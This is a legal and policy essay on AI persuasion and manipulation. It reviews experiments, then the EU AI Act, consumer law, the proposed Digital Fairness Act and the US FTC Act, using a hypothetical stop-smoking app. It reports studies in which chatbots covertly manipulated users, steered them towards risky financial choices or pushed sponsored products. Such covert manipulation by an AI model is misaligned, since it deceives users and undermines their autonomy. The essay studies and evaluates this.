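Findings differ on how much tailoring adds to a good generic argument. Akbulut and colleagues contrast two earlier studies. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI-written messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Hackenburg's team found in 2025 that personalisation added little to political persuasion and that factual content mattered more. The studies defined and applied personalisation differently, which may partly explain the difference in results.

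The effect of targeting may also depend on the topic. Velez and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which both random and targeted messages changed opinions about basic income, but only targeted messages clearly changed opinions about an immigration policy. In the shopping experiments, users chose sponsored books more often when the models tailored their praise of those books to the user. But the models determined when to tailor the praise, so some other feature of those conversations may explain the difference.

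On political questions, most of AI's influence seems to come from generic arguments, so a law aimed only at personalisation would leave most of it unregulated. Health behaviour could be different, because a smoker may already accept every general argument for quitting and still need the right message at the right moment.

### Whether disclosure reduces the effect

Velez and colleagues' results suggest that people don't simply discount persuasion they recognise, so a duty to disclose may not be a simple remedy. Participants in the open conversation were far more likely to see an attempt to persuade them than the control group, which had a neutral chat, yet the open conversation changed their opinions considerably. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

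The labels in the shopping experiments did little better. Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked those books "Sponsored". The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that participants noticed the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot was saying. A label on a book also does not show that the chatbot is talking down the alternatives.

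Smith and colleagues tested a much more detailed disclosure. They asked 488 US adults to seek advice from the manipulative chatbot, which secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants saw an interface called DISARM, which showed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged suspect replies, which users could open to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the tactic explained and the hidden aim named.

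Participants without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. The experiment compared the whole DISARM interface with no disclosure, so it does not show whether the explanations caused the reduction or whether a blunt warning would have been enough.

DISARM took its manipulation labels from the chatbot's own record of the tactics it had chosen, rather than detecting manipulation itself. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. A company could provide this kind of disclosure about its own system if the system recorded its tactics, but an outside regulator with only the transcripts would struggle to check it.

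Smith and colleagues tested only harmful aims. If the stop-smoking app explained its emotional tactics in the same way, users might also resist the tactics and lose any benefit from them, or they might accept the tactics because they want to quit. The experiment does not show which would happen, because its participants had no reason to share the chatbot's aim.

### Influence meant to help

Some of the clearest results on influence meant to help come from AI conversations about conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) followed participants for two months. Velez and colleagues cite a November 2026 review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, somewhat more than their own open conversation achieved on basic income. A 2025 follow-up by Boissin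 and colleagues found that the method works even when people think the AI is human.

But Costello and other researchers reported in 2026 that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. A method's effectiveness is therefore no evidence that its purpose is good, so a legal exception for helpful influence could not rest on effectiveness alone.

The evidence on health is weaker. Salvi and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models wrote persuasive pro-vaccination messages, but such messages may not lead people to get vaccinated. In the health part of Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, participants chose between two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger and the other less likely to cause side effects. The model instructed to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than one-sided reviews did. Without those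 instructions, the model was worse than the reviews at strengthening existing preferences.

Neither model significantly changed whether people would consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model repetitive on health topics, and that the reviews may have been unusually convincing. Choosing a supplement once is also much easier than giving up an addiction.

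These experiments recorded opinions, purchases, donations and minutes of conversation, but did not track participants' long-term health, savings or happiness. Part of the argument for beneficial manipulation depends on people approving afterwards, and the experiments offer little evidence about that either. The closest test was at the end of the shopping experiments, when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept the book, whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

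Salvi and colleagues then revealed the sponsored books and the purpose of the experiment, and let everyone choose again. In the groups that had faced active persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Most of these people stood by their choice, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But the book was inexpensive, and they had chosen it only minutes earlier.

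## The EU AI Act: a ban that depends on significant harm

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Neither contains an exception for good purposes. A company that manipulates people for their own benefit avoids the ban only if one of the ban's general conditions is not met. For most helpful systems, the unmet condition is significant harm.

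The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these conditions at length. Under paragraph 57 of the February 2025 text, authorities should read the bans narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines.

### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

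1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of *materially distorting* behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
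4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition.

Under the Act's current definitions, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an app is on the market once a business supplies it in the EU, even for free. The ban covers the company that develops a system (the provider) and an organisation that uses it, such as a clinic (the deployer). Private users are not deployers, so a wife who asked a chatbot for manipulative messages to make her husband stop smoking would not break the Act. The chatbot's provider would still have to comply with it.

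The software must also be an AI system, meaning it infers from its input how to produce its output. If version 2 of the stop-smoking app showed every user the same video with the same hidden frames, it might not be an AI system. It probably would be one if it learned from each user's data which images to hide and when.

**The technique.** Any one of the three kinds of technique is enough. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds. Other examples are much closer to everyday app design, such as drawing users' attention to one thing so that they miss another, or altering their sense of time. Manipulative techniques do not have to be hidden. Recital 29, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, extends the ban to influence that people notice but cannot control or resist.

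The word "purposefully" seems to require a manipulator with a purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critical study of how the law handles false and misleading output from generative AI, reads the ban as limited to intentional manipulation. The Commission disagrees, and under paragraph 67 of its guidelines, a technique qualifies if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if nobody intends harm. Under paragraph 69, a system can fall under the ban even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone.

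The Commission has the stronger argument, because Article 5(1)(a) refers to "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The Commission concludes from those words, in paragraph 76, that intent is not required. Good motives therefore do not protect a provider, but it does have some protection if the manipulation is merely incidental and it has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

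To decide whether a technique materially distorts behaviour, authorities normally ask how it would affect an average member of the group it targets, an approach the Commission takes from consumer law. If a system tailors its influence too closely to each user for that test to work, they can look at its effect on the individual instead.

To make an informed decision, people need to know their options and the risks and benefits of each. The Commission adds that they need to know how the AI system may affect their behaviour. Users of version 2 know that cigarettes are bad for them and may badly want to quit, but they cannot take account of hidden images that nobody has told them about. If an image makes a user refuse a cigarette they would otherwise have smoked, the app has probably distorted their behaviour in the legal sense, even though they hoped to refuse.

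The ban is unlikely to apply if the images have no effect. The effect does not need to have happened yet, but there must be enough evidence, including scientific evidence, that the technique can produce it. Doubts about whether subliminal techniques work would therefore help the company in court.

**Significant harm.** The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act does not define "significant", so the Commission borrows five considerations from other areas of EU law. They could apply to a stop-smoking app as follows:

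| Consideration | What makes harm more significant | Possible example in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious effects that can be observed objectively | Severe depression, as opposed to irritability |
| Context and cumulative effects | Existing problems, or small effects that add up | Images that make an already anxious user a little more anxious every day |
| Scale and intensity | Many people affected, or strong effects | Panic attacks among thousands of users |
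| Vulnerability | Effects on children, older people or people with disabilities | Distress among teenage smokers |
| Duration and reversibility | Lasting or irreversible effects | An anxiety disorder that outlasts nicotine withdrawal |

When harm has not yet occurred, authorities assess the causal link by asking whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The Commission recommends telling users how the system works and what its limits are, giving them control over it, and following industry standards. A company is not responsible for harm from causes it could neither control nor foresee. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of unknown events in their private life. A stop-smoking company would find it harder to use this defence, since low mood is a common symptom of nicotine withdrawal.

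### Vulnerable groups

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. This ban also requires material distortion and significant harm, but it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or proof that the system appreciably impaired an informed decision. The Commission explains in paragraph 113 that people in these groups already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions and cannot protect themselves as other adults might.

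One of the Commission's examples is a toy that offers children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a robot meant to assist older people that forces them into activities against their will and seriously worsens their mental health. The ban applies to the robot despite its helpful purpose. The Commission also stresses that the ban does not cover the many assistive robots, health apps and learning tools that benefit such groups without causing serious harm.

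The list of vulnerabilities is closed. It includes extreme poverty and can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt. It does not include being a smoker, nor does it include loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. If a company exploits an adult's loneliness or craving for nicotine, the ban would therefore apply under Article 5(1)(a), if at all.

If the stop-smoking app targeted teenagers, Article 5(1)(b) could apply, and the authorities would be less tolerant of side effects. The Commission considers that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children, and it recommends caution when the evidence is uncertain.

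### Helpful systems: harm or consent

The Commission gives two reasons why the subliminal stop-smoking chatbot in its guidelines is not banned. The first is that the discomfort of quitting is temporary. This fits the rest of the guidelines, which treat bruises and passing discomfort as minor harms. The second, that the health benefits outweigh the discomfort, is harder to base on the law.

Article 5 does not mention weighing benefits against harm, and its wording counts against doing so, because significant harm to one person is enough to meet the ban's harm requirement. A company would therefore have difficulty arguing that saving hundreds of users from lung cancer makes up for driving a few into severe depression. A stronger defence would be that the discomfort is slight.

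The Commission also assumes that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits. An app that used the same flashes to sell an expensive subscription could not rely on the example, though the ban would apply only if significant harm was likely.

In paragraph 130, the Commission discusses a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language better and faster. It does not consider this manipulative if the system operates transparently and users make a free and informed choice to use it. This conclusion depends on consent. In the smoking example, the Commission relies instead on the absence of significant harm, and does not say whether the chatbot's users knew of the subliminal techniques or agreed to them.

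Article 5(1)(a) lists subliminal techniques separately from manipulative ones, so the language course could still use a subliminal technique even if it is found not to be manipulative. The hidden words stay hidden even if the learner has agreed to them. Consent is a stronger argument that the course does not materially distort the learner's behaviour, since a learner who knows about the hidden words and still chooses the course has made an informed decision.

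A company relying on the smoking example needs evidence about its users' health. It would probably have to collect that evidence itself, because experiments on AI persuasion have mostly measured opinions, purchases and donations. A company relying on the language example needs a record of what it told users and what they agreed to. The company behind Version 2 can use only the argument about harm, because it doesn't tell users about the hidden images. If it described the images and asked permission first, it could use both arguments. It is less clear whether consent would still protect the company if the images caused serious damage, because users can't really give informed consent to a risk nobody told them about.

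The Commission also says the ban does not cover security training that sends people fake phishing messages, which imitate the emails fraudsters use to steal passwords. The messages may exploit people's biases without their knowledge, but the deception is temporary, serves to train them and causes no significant harm. Asking for consent before each message would make the training ineffective.

A good purpose does not exempt a system from the ban if it is likely to cause serious harm. In another of the Commission's examples, a provider builds a well-being chatbot to support a healthy lifestyle and offer tailored exercise advice, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, the ban applies even if the provider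 did not intend this. It is enough that the chatbot can distort behaviour in this harmful way and that the provider has not taken appropriate precautions.

### Open messages and the disappointed character

Version 1 of the app, which sends accurate information openly, counts as lawful persuasion in the Commission's terms if it explains its aims and how it works and helps users to evaluate what they read. But the Commission cites a Court of Justice judgment to show that accurate information can still mislead through its presentation. A warning like Sunstein's about a "tripled" risk of heart disease, when the risk is tiny, might mislead in this way.

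The language model behind version 1 might also generate false information. The Commission is fairly lenient about such errors if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but less so if the system is meant for a sensitive field, such as health. It would therefore be more lenient with the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that invents a statistic about smoking than with the provider of a stop-smoking app that does the same. The ban still applies only if the error is likely to cause significant harm. An exaggerated cancer statistic that frightens someone into quitting probably wouldn't meet that condition, but false advice about combining medicines could.

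Version 5, with its hurt and disappointed character, falls between two of the Commission's examples. The first, which the Commission presents as a case of psychological harm, is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The second is a companion system that is appealing and keeps users engaged, but is not likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The Commission does not regard the second system as banned.

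The company behind version 5 could argue that users see the character's disappointment and know it is artificial. This would help but might not be enough, since the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. Similarly, according to a footnote in the guidelines, deceptive techniques may still distort users' behaviour even when they are told that they are talking to a machine. The company's position would be weaker if it had timed the messages for moments when its data showed the user was lonely. The Commission counts messages tailored to a person's data or vulnerabilities as a manipulative technique if they influence the person to the point of significant harm.

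Harm would probably decide the case. The 98 seconds of extra conversation that De Freitas and colleagues measured after a "one more thing" message would fall far short of the threshold. But the Commission accepts that short-term effects may matter more if they are frequent, and that psychological harm can build up unseen. A user who gave up cigarettes but withdrew from friends and could not sleep without the character's approval might have swapped one dependency for another. The company could point to the health benefits of quitting. The Commission treats withdrawal symptoms as an unavoidable part of quitting, but the company could not say the same of the new dependency, because version 1 offers a way to quit without it.

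### Medical treatment and the dropped exemption

Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The bans on manipulation and exploitation have no such exception in their text. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have allowed subliminal techniques for approved therapeutic purposes if the people exposed to them, or their legal guardians, gave specific informed consent. The enacted Article 5 does not include this exemption. A post on OECD.AI, a policy website run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, quotes the Parliament's draft.

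The Parliament's version of the ban already required significant harm, so harmless therapy did not need the draft exemption. The exemption would have mattered only for subliminal therapy that was likely to cause significant harm, which is where patients most need protection. Its defenders could answer that patients often accept serious risks for a cure, as they do in surgery, but surgery is an established medical treatment and subliminal therapy is not.

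Recital 29 keeps part of the idea. The Commission explains that the bans do not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation, if it follows the applicable law and medical standards. These include explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. Unlike the Parliament's draft, the recital applies to both bans and to more than subliminal techniques. However, it has less legal force, because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles.

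A clinic that treats nicotine dependence could rely on the recital if it explained the hidden images to its patients, obtained their explicit consent and followed medical standards. Medical standards may be the hardest condition to meet, because the technique has so little evidence behind it. A company that offers version 2 in an app store would struggle to show that it provides medical treatment, and its users have not consented. It would have to argue instead that the app causes no significant harm. That argument requires neither consent nor compliance with medical standards, so a harmless commercial app may face fewer conditions under Article 5 than a clinic that relies on the recital.

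### Whether the threshold leaves autonomy unprotected

According to the Commission, the two bans are meant to protect autonomy and well-being, and they rest on the right to human dignity. But a system can seriously impair someone's autonomy without falling under either ban if nobody is likely to suffer significant harm, which critics see as a gap.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm because it subverts a person's ability to deliberate, but it may or may not cause outcome harm. They observe that the AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. By their account, version 2 harms every user who sees a hidden image, including those who quit and live longer, but Article 5 does not cover that harm.

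The Future of Privacy Forum describes the significant-harm threshold as high and partly subjective. It notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses the broader idea of a "significant effect" in its rules on automated decisions. Using people's profiles to target political messages could have a significant effect on citizens without causing them significant harm. *Beyond Accuracy* adds the example of chatbots that mislead people with plausible output that is not strictly false. The paper wrongly assumes that the ban requires intent, but its objection to the harm threshold does not depend on that assumption.

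The main argument for requiring significant harm is the size of the penalty. A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites these fines, and the ban's interference with other people's freedoms, when it calls for a narrow reading. It would be hard to justify such a penalty for every app that uses a slightly misleading countdown or a guilt-inducing reminder. Consumer law and data protection law also protect autonomy when a system causes less serious harm.

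This is a good reason to keep trivial manipulation out of Article 5, but it doesn't show that significant harm is the only suitable threshold. The figures are maximum fines, and the Act already sets lower maximums for less serious violations. Legislators could have placed harmless but covert manipulation in a lower tier.

Article 5 can also protect consent directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban does not require proof of significant harm in each case, because legislators treated the practice as abusive in itself. The maximum fines are the same as for Article 5's other bans.

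However, intimate images are much easier to define than manipulation. An authority can look at an image and ask whether the person shown agreed to it, while philosophers still disagree about whether an honest but frightening photograph of a lung is manipulative. The case for a harm threshold is therefore strongest for borderline techniques such as emotional appeals. It is weaker for hidden images, which are easy to define and for which a company could simply ask users' consent. A ban on using subliminal techniques without explicit consent would cover version 2 and still allow the language course.

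### Amendments and enforcement

The Digital Omnibus did not change the bans on manipulation and exploitation. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of July 2026 shows no changes to Article 5(1)(a) or (b).

The Commission published the guidelines on 4 February 2025. According to heise online's *AI Act in practice*, formal adoption would follow once they had been translated into all the official EU languages. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives 29 July 2025 as the date when all the language versions became available.

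National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5. Many countries were slow to set up their systems. Only eight member states had told the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). The same report says enforcement by the Commission's AI Office now covers prohibited practices as well as providers of general-purpose AI models.

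Some of the most prominent enforcement activity has concerned problems other than manipulation. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a law firm's summary of the amendment, mentions formal investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators into AI-generated sexualised images. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the EU's rules.

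Hidden influence is also hard to detect. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, and the authority can act on its own initiative. But users of version 2 do not know about the hidden images, and those who have quit have little reason to look for them. An authority may never hear of the app unless an employee speaks up or an outside researcher examines the videos frame by frame.

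## Consumer law: protection that does not wait for serious harm

A stop-smoking app that harms nobody falls outside the AI Act's ban on manipulation, but its seller must still comply with consumer law, which in the EU mainly means the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, calls the directive a "safety net" in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), because it applies in every sector while newer laws deal with particular problems.

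### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The directive applies to *traders*, meaning people and organisations acting for purposes related to their trade, business, craft or profession. It covers whatever they do in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Products include services and digital content, such as apps.

Most of the directive's tests depend on a *transactional decision*. This is a consumer's decision about whether or how to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or whether to use a contractual right. Deciding to do nothing also counts, so a user who lets a subscription renew has made one.

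Under the directive, a practice is *misleading* if it is likely to change a consumer's transactional decision by giving false information, presenting true information deceptively, or leaving out something important that the consumer needs to know. A practice is *aggressive* if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice, and is likely to change a transactional decision as a result. Undue influence here means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

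A general clause covers practices that are neither misleading nor aggressive. It bans conduct that is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour and falls short of *professional diligence*, the skill, care and good faith that people can reasonably expect of a trader. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. A company that made this false claim about its app would break the rule even if believing the claim helped some users to quit.

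Material distortion means much the same here as in the AI Act, except that the decision affected must be transactional. The directive does not require significant harm. Under Article 11, authorities and courts can stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice held that giving one customer wrong information was a misleading practice, although it cost him very little. The customer wanted to change cable companies and asked his Hungarian provider which period his last bill covered. The provider gave him the wrong date, so he paid two companies for a few days. The Court held that it did not matter whether the provider had meant to mislead him.

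Authorities normally judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases, and the Court accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that these can impair even an average consumer's decisions. The case concerned an Italian lender that offered customers loans and insurance together, which the Court held was not aggressive in itself. An authority therefore has to show that a particular sales method is likely to distort decisions, not just that people have biases.

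### Hidden cues that renew a subscription

Suppose the company behind version 2 of the stop-smoking app charges €10 a month. In the week before each renewal, the app flashes cheerful images of the company logo, too briefly for users to notice. The company believes that people who cancel will start smoking again, and its records support this.

The flashes are meant to influence a transactional decision, and the company would struggle to show that they meet the standard of professional diligence. EU media law already bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications, which suggests that honest traders do not use them. The practice is unfair if the flashes are likely to make an average user renew instead of cancelling. The company could dispute that effect by arguing that subliminal images do not work, but it would have to explain why it used them.

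It could not defend itself by showing that subscribers were better off, even though a user who would otherwise have cancelled in March and relapsed in April may have gained years of life for €10 a month. The legal test compares the decision the user made with the one they would have made without the flashes, regardless of which was wiser. In this respect, the directive protects people's control over their purchases even when a trader knows better.

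A cancer charity might use the same hidden images in a free app that carries no advertising and doesn't sell users' data. Because the charity would have nothing to sell, it would probably not be acting as a trader or promoting a product commercially. A health ministry that gave the app to every smoker could fall outside the directive for the same reason. Users of these apps would be just as unaware of the images as the paying subscribers are.

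However, the directive can also apply to public bodies and charities. In *BKK Mobil Oil* (2013), a German health insurer had warned its members that they could lose money by switching to another fund. The Court of Justice held that the directive applied, even though the insurer was a public body with a task in the public interest. A public insurer that used a stop-smoking app to keep its members could therefore be a trader, as could a charity that sold subscriptions to such an app.

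Two other EU laws cover part of what the directive leaves out. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies only to online platforms, which publish content supplied by their users, and exempts most small ones. It also excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) treats this exclusion as a deliberate gap. The General Data Protection Regulation applies to more organizations, requiring charities and public agencies, as well as companies, to process personal data fairly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, understands this to rule out processing that is unexpected or misleading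 to the person concerned. A charity that used records of a user's relapses to time its hidden images would probably violate this requirement, but one that showed everyone the same video might not be using personal data.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (COM(2026) 1100), published on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive. It would turn the existing rules on unfair, misleading and aggressive practices into a regulation, in place of 27 sets of national rules. It would also add rules on dark patterns, addictive design, profiling and several other practices. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that deceives or manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make.

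The Commission's proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still change it. The new rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers a short time for businesses to redesign their interfaces.

Some companies doubt that the EU needs new rules. Apple, Google and TikTok were among those that told the Commission existing law already dealt with the harms (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, agrees in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that existing law often prohibits deceptive design. But such design has spread anyway, which Domínguez de Olazábal blames on the complicated legal assessments that regulators have to make in each case.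 BEUC cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps.

Article 10(1) would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The wording resembles that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. A new blacklist would name ten designs that are always unfair, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

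Whether version 2 of the app breaches Article 10 could depend on how the word "otherwise" is read. If it means that manipulation is one way of distorting economic behaviour, hidden images that only make people refuse cigarettes may be outside the ban. If manipulating consumers is enough on its own, the images could be unlawful whatever they make people do. The second reading would bring Article 10 close to a rule based on method, though it would still apply only to traders.

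**Profiling (Articles 12 and 13).** *Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests or health. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses specially protected data, such as health data. A stop-smoking company therefore could not use its record of a user's relapses to target that user with ads for nicotine patches, even if the patches would help.

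Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Charging a desperate smoker a higher price could violate it, while offering the same person a discount probably would not. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable, which makes both bans narrower than they first appear.

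The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 does not include this broader ban. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) objects that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor, shop compulsively or see themselves as losers. Meineck would ban all tracking and profiling for advertising and rely on advertisements that match their surroundings, such as those for sports equipment in a fitness app.

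A ban on exploiting vulnerability would still have required a decision about whether it covered helpful advertising. An advertiser might infer from someone's late-night searches that they are anxious about money, then show them an advertisement for either an expensive loan or a free debt advice service. Both advertisements take advantage of the same weak moment. Meineck's rule would stop both, but a ban on exploitation might stop only the loan advertisement, depending on how courts defined exploitation.

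The general clause may offer some protection, because Article 5(3) of the proposal would update the test for vulnerable consumers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. But the circumstances must be serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment, so severe nicotine withdrawal might qualify but an ordinary lonely evening might not. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that loneliness, exhaustion and money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure.

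*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) states that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. The main duty would be to let users turn these features off.

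The Commission considered requiring companies to turn addictive design features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises this choice for leaving users to protect themselves, and fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people came to resent the privacy rules behind them. Among people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in to such features.

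Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a company could use an off switch as a defence against the ban on manipulation. The proposal ought to settle this. The character in version 5 of the app might have a switch in its settings, but a user who has grown attached to the character may be the least likely to turn it off.

National authorities now enforce the directive. Under the proposed changes, the Commission could also investigate infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. These powers would cover only rules that apply directly, which is one reason for replacing the directive with a regulation. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that the powers belong to a separate enforcement reform. Parliament and the Council would therefore have to agree on both the regulation and the enforcement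 reform.

Sibony and colleagues also call the regulation's title a misnomer, because the regulation would cover unfair practices in shops and on doorsteps as well as online. They support letting the Commission update the blacklist, but think this power should extend to the whole list and not only to digital practices.

### Whether the proposal makes room for design that promotes well-being

The wording of Article 10(1) contains no exemption for manipulative interfaces that benefit their users. If an advertiser uses health data to target an advertisement, Article 12 treats it the same way whether it promotes nicotine patches or any other product. Article 13 is more flexible because its ban on personalised prices depends on whether they are likely to cause harm.

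Article 17 takes a different approach to helpful design by letting users decide whether to keep persuasive features. Many stop-smoking apps count the days since the last cigarette, and a long run gives some users a good reason not to start again. If a regulator treated the counter as an engagement streak, the company could probably keep it by letting users turn it off. A counter that rewarded people for opening the app every day, long after they had stopped craving cigarettes, would be harder to defend as a health feature.

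An opt-in rule might suit helpful apps even better. People who download a stop-smoking app have a reason to accept some pressure, so the company could ask during set-up whether they want a streak or a character who checks on them each evening. Their answers would also give the company evidence of consent. The rule would mainly hurt services whose users never asked for help and would not choose these features if asked.

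The proposal would not help users of the charity's free app, because its new rules, like the directive's, apply only to commercial practices between businesses and consumers. The proposal does clarify, as Sibony and colleagues note, that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. A company that used hidden images to keep people in a free, advertising-funded app could therefore violate the regulation without selling them anything.

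### The United States: deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses separate tests for unfairness and deception, and it considers benefits to consumers only in the unfairness test.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading point is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC does not need to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. If a company falsely advertises that nine out of ten users quit within a month, it deceives its customers even if most of them are later glad they bought the app.

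The FTC's advertising guide for small businesses also describes subliminal messages in advertisements as deceptive if they could affect consumers' behaviour, but notes that most experts doubt they work.

A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
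3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Substantial injury usually means loss of money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss can be enough if it affects many people. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional distress and other subjective harms do not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Someone whose only complaint is that an app bypassed their judgment would therefore have a weak case.

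The FTC used the unfairness test against Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*. It alleged that a confusing arrangement of buttons led players to buy things by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. In a settlement announced in 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The unwanted charges were a clear financial injury, and players gained little from the layout.

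Benefits could matter much more in a health case. Suppose a stop-smoking app makes thousands of people healthier but causes panic attacks in a few. The third condition lets the company argue that the health benefits outweigh the panic attacks, which the wording of the EU's AI Act does not clearly allow. That argument would be weaker if a simple warning could have prevented the panic attacks without making the app less effective.

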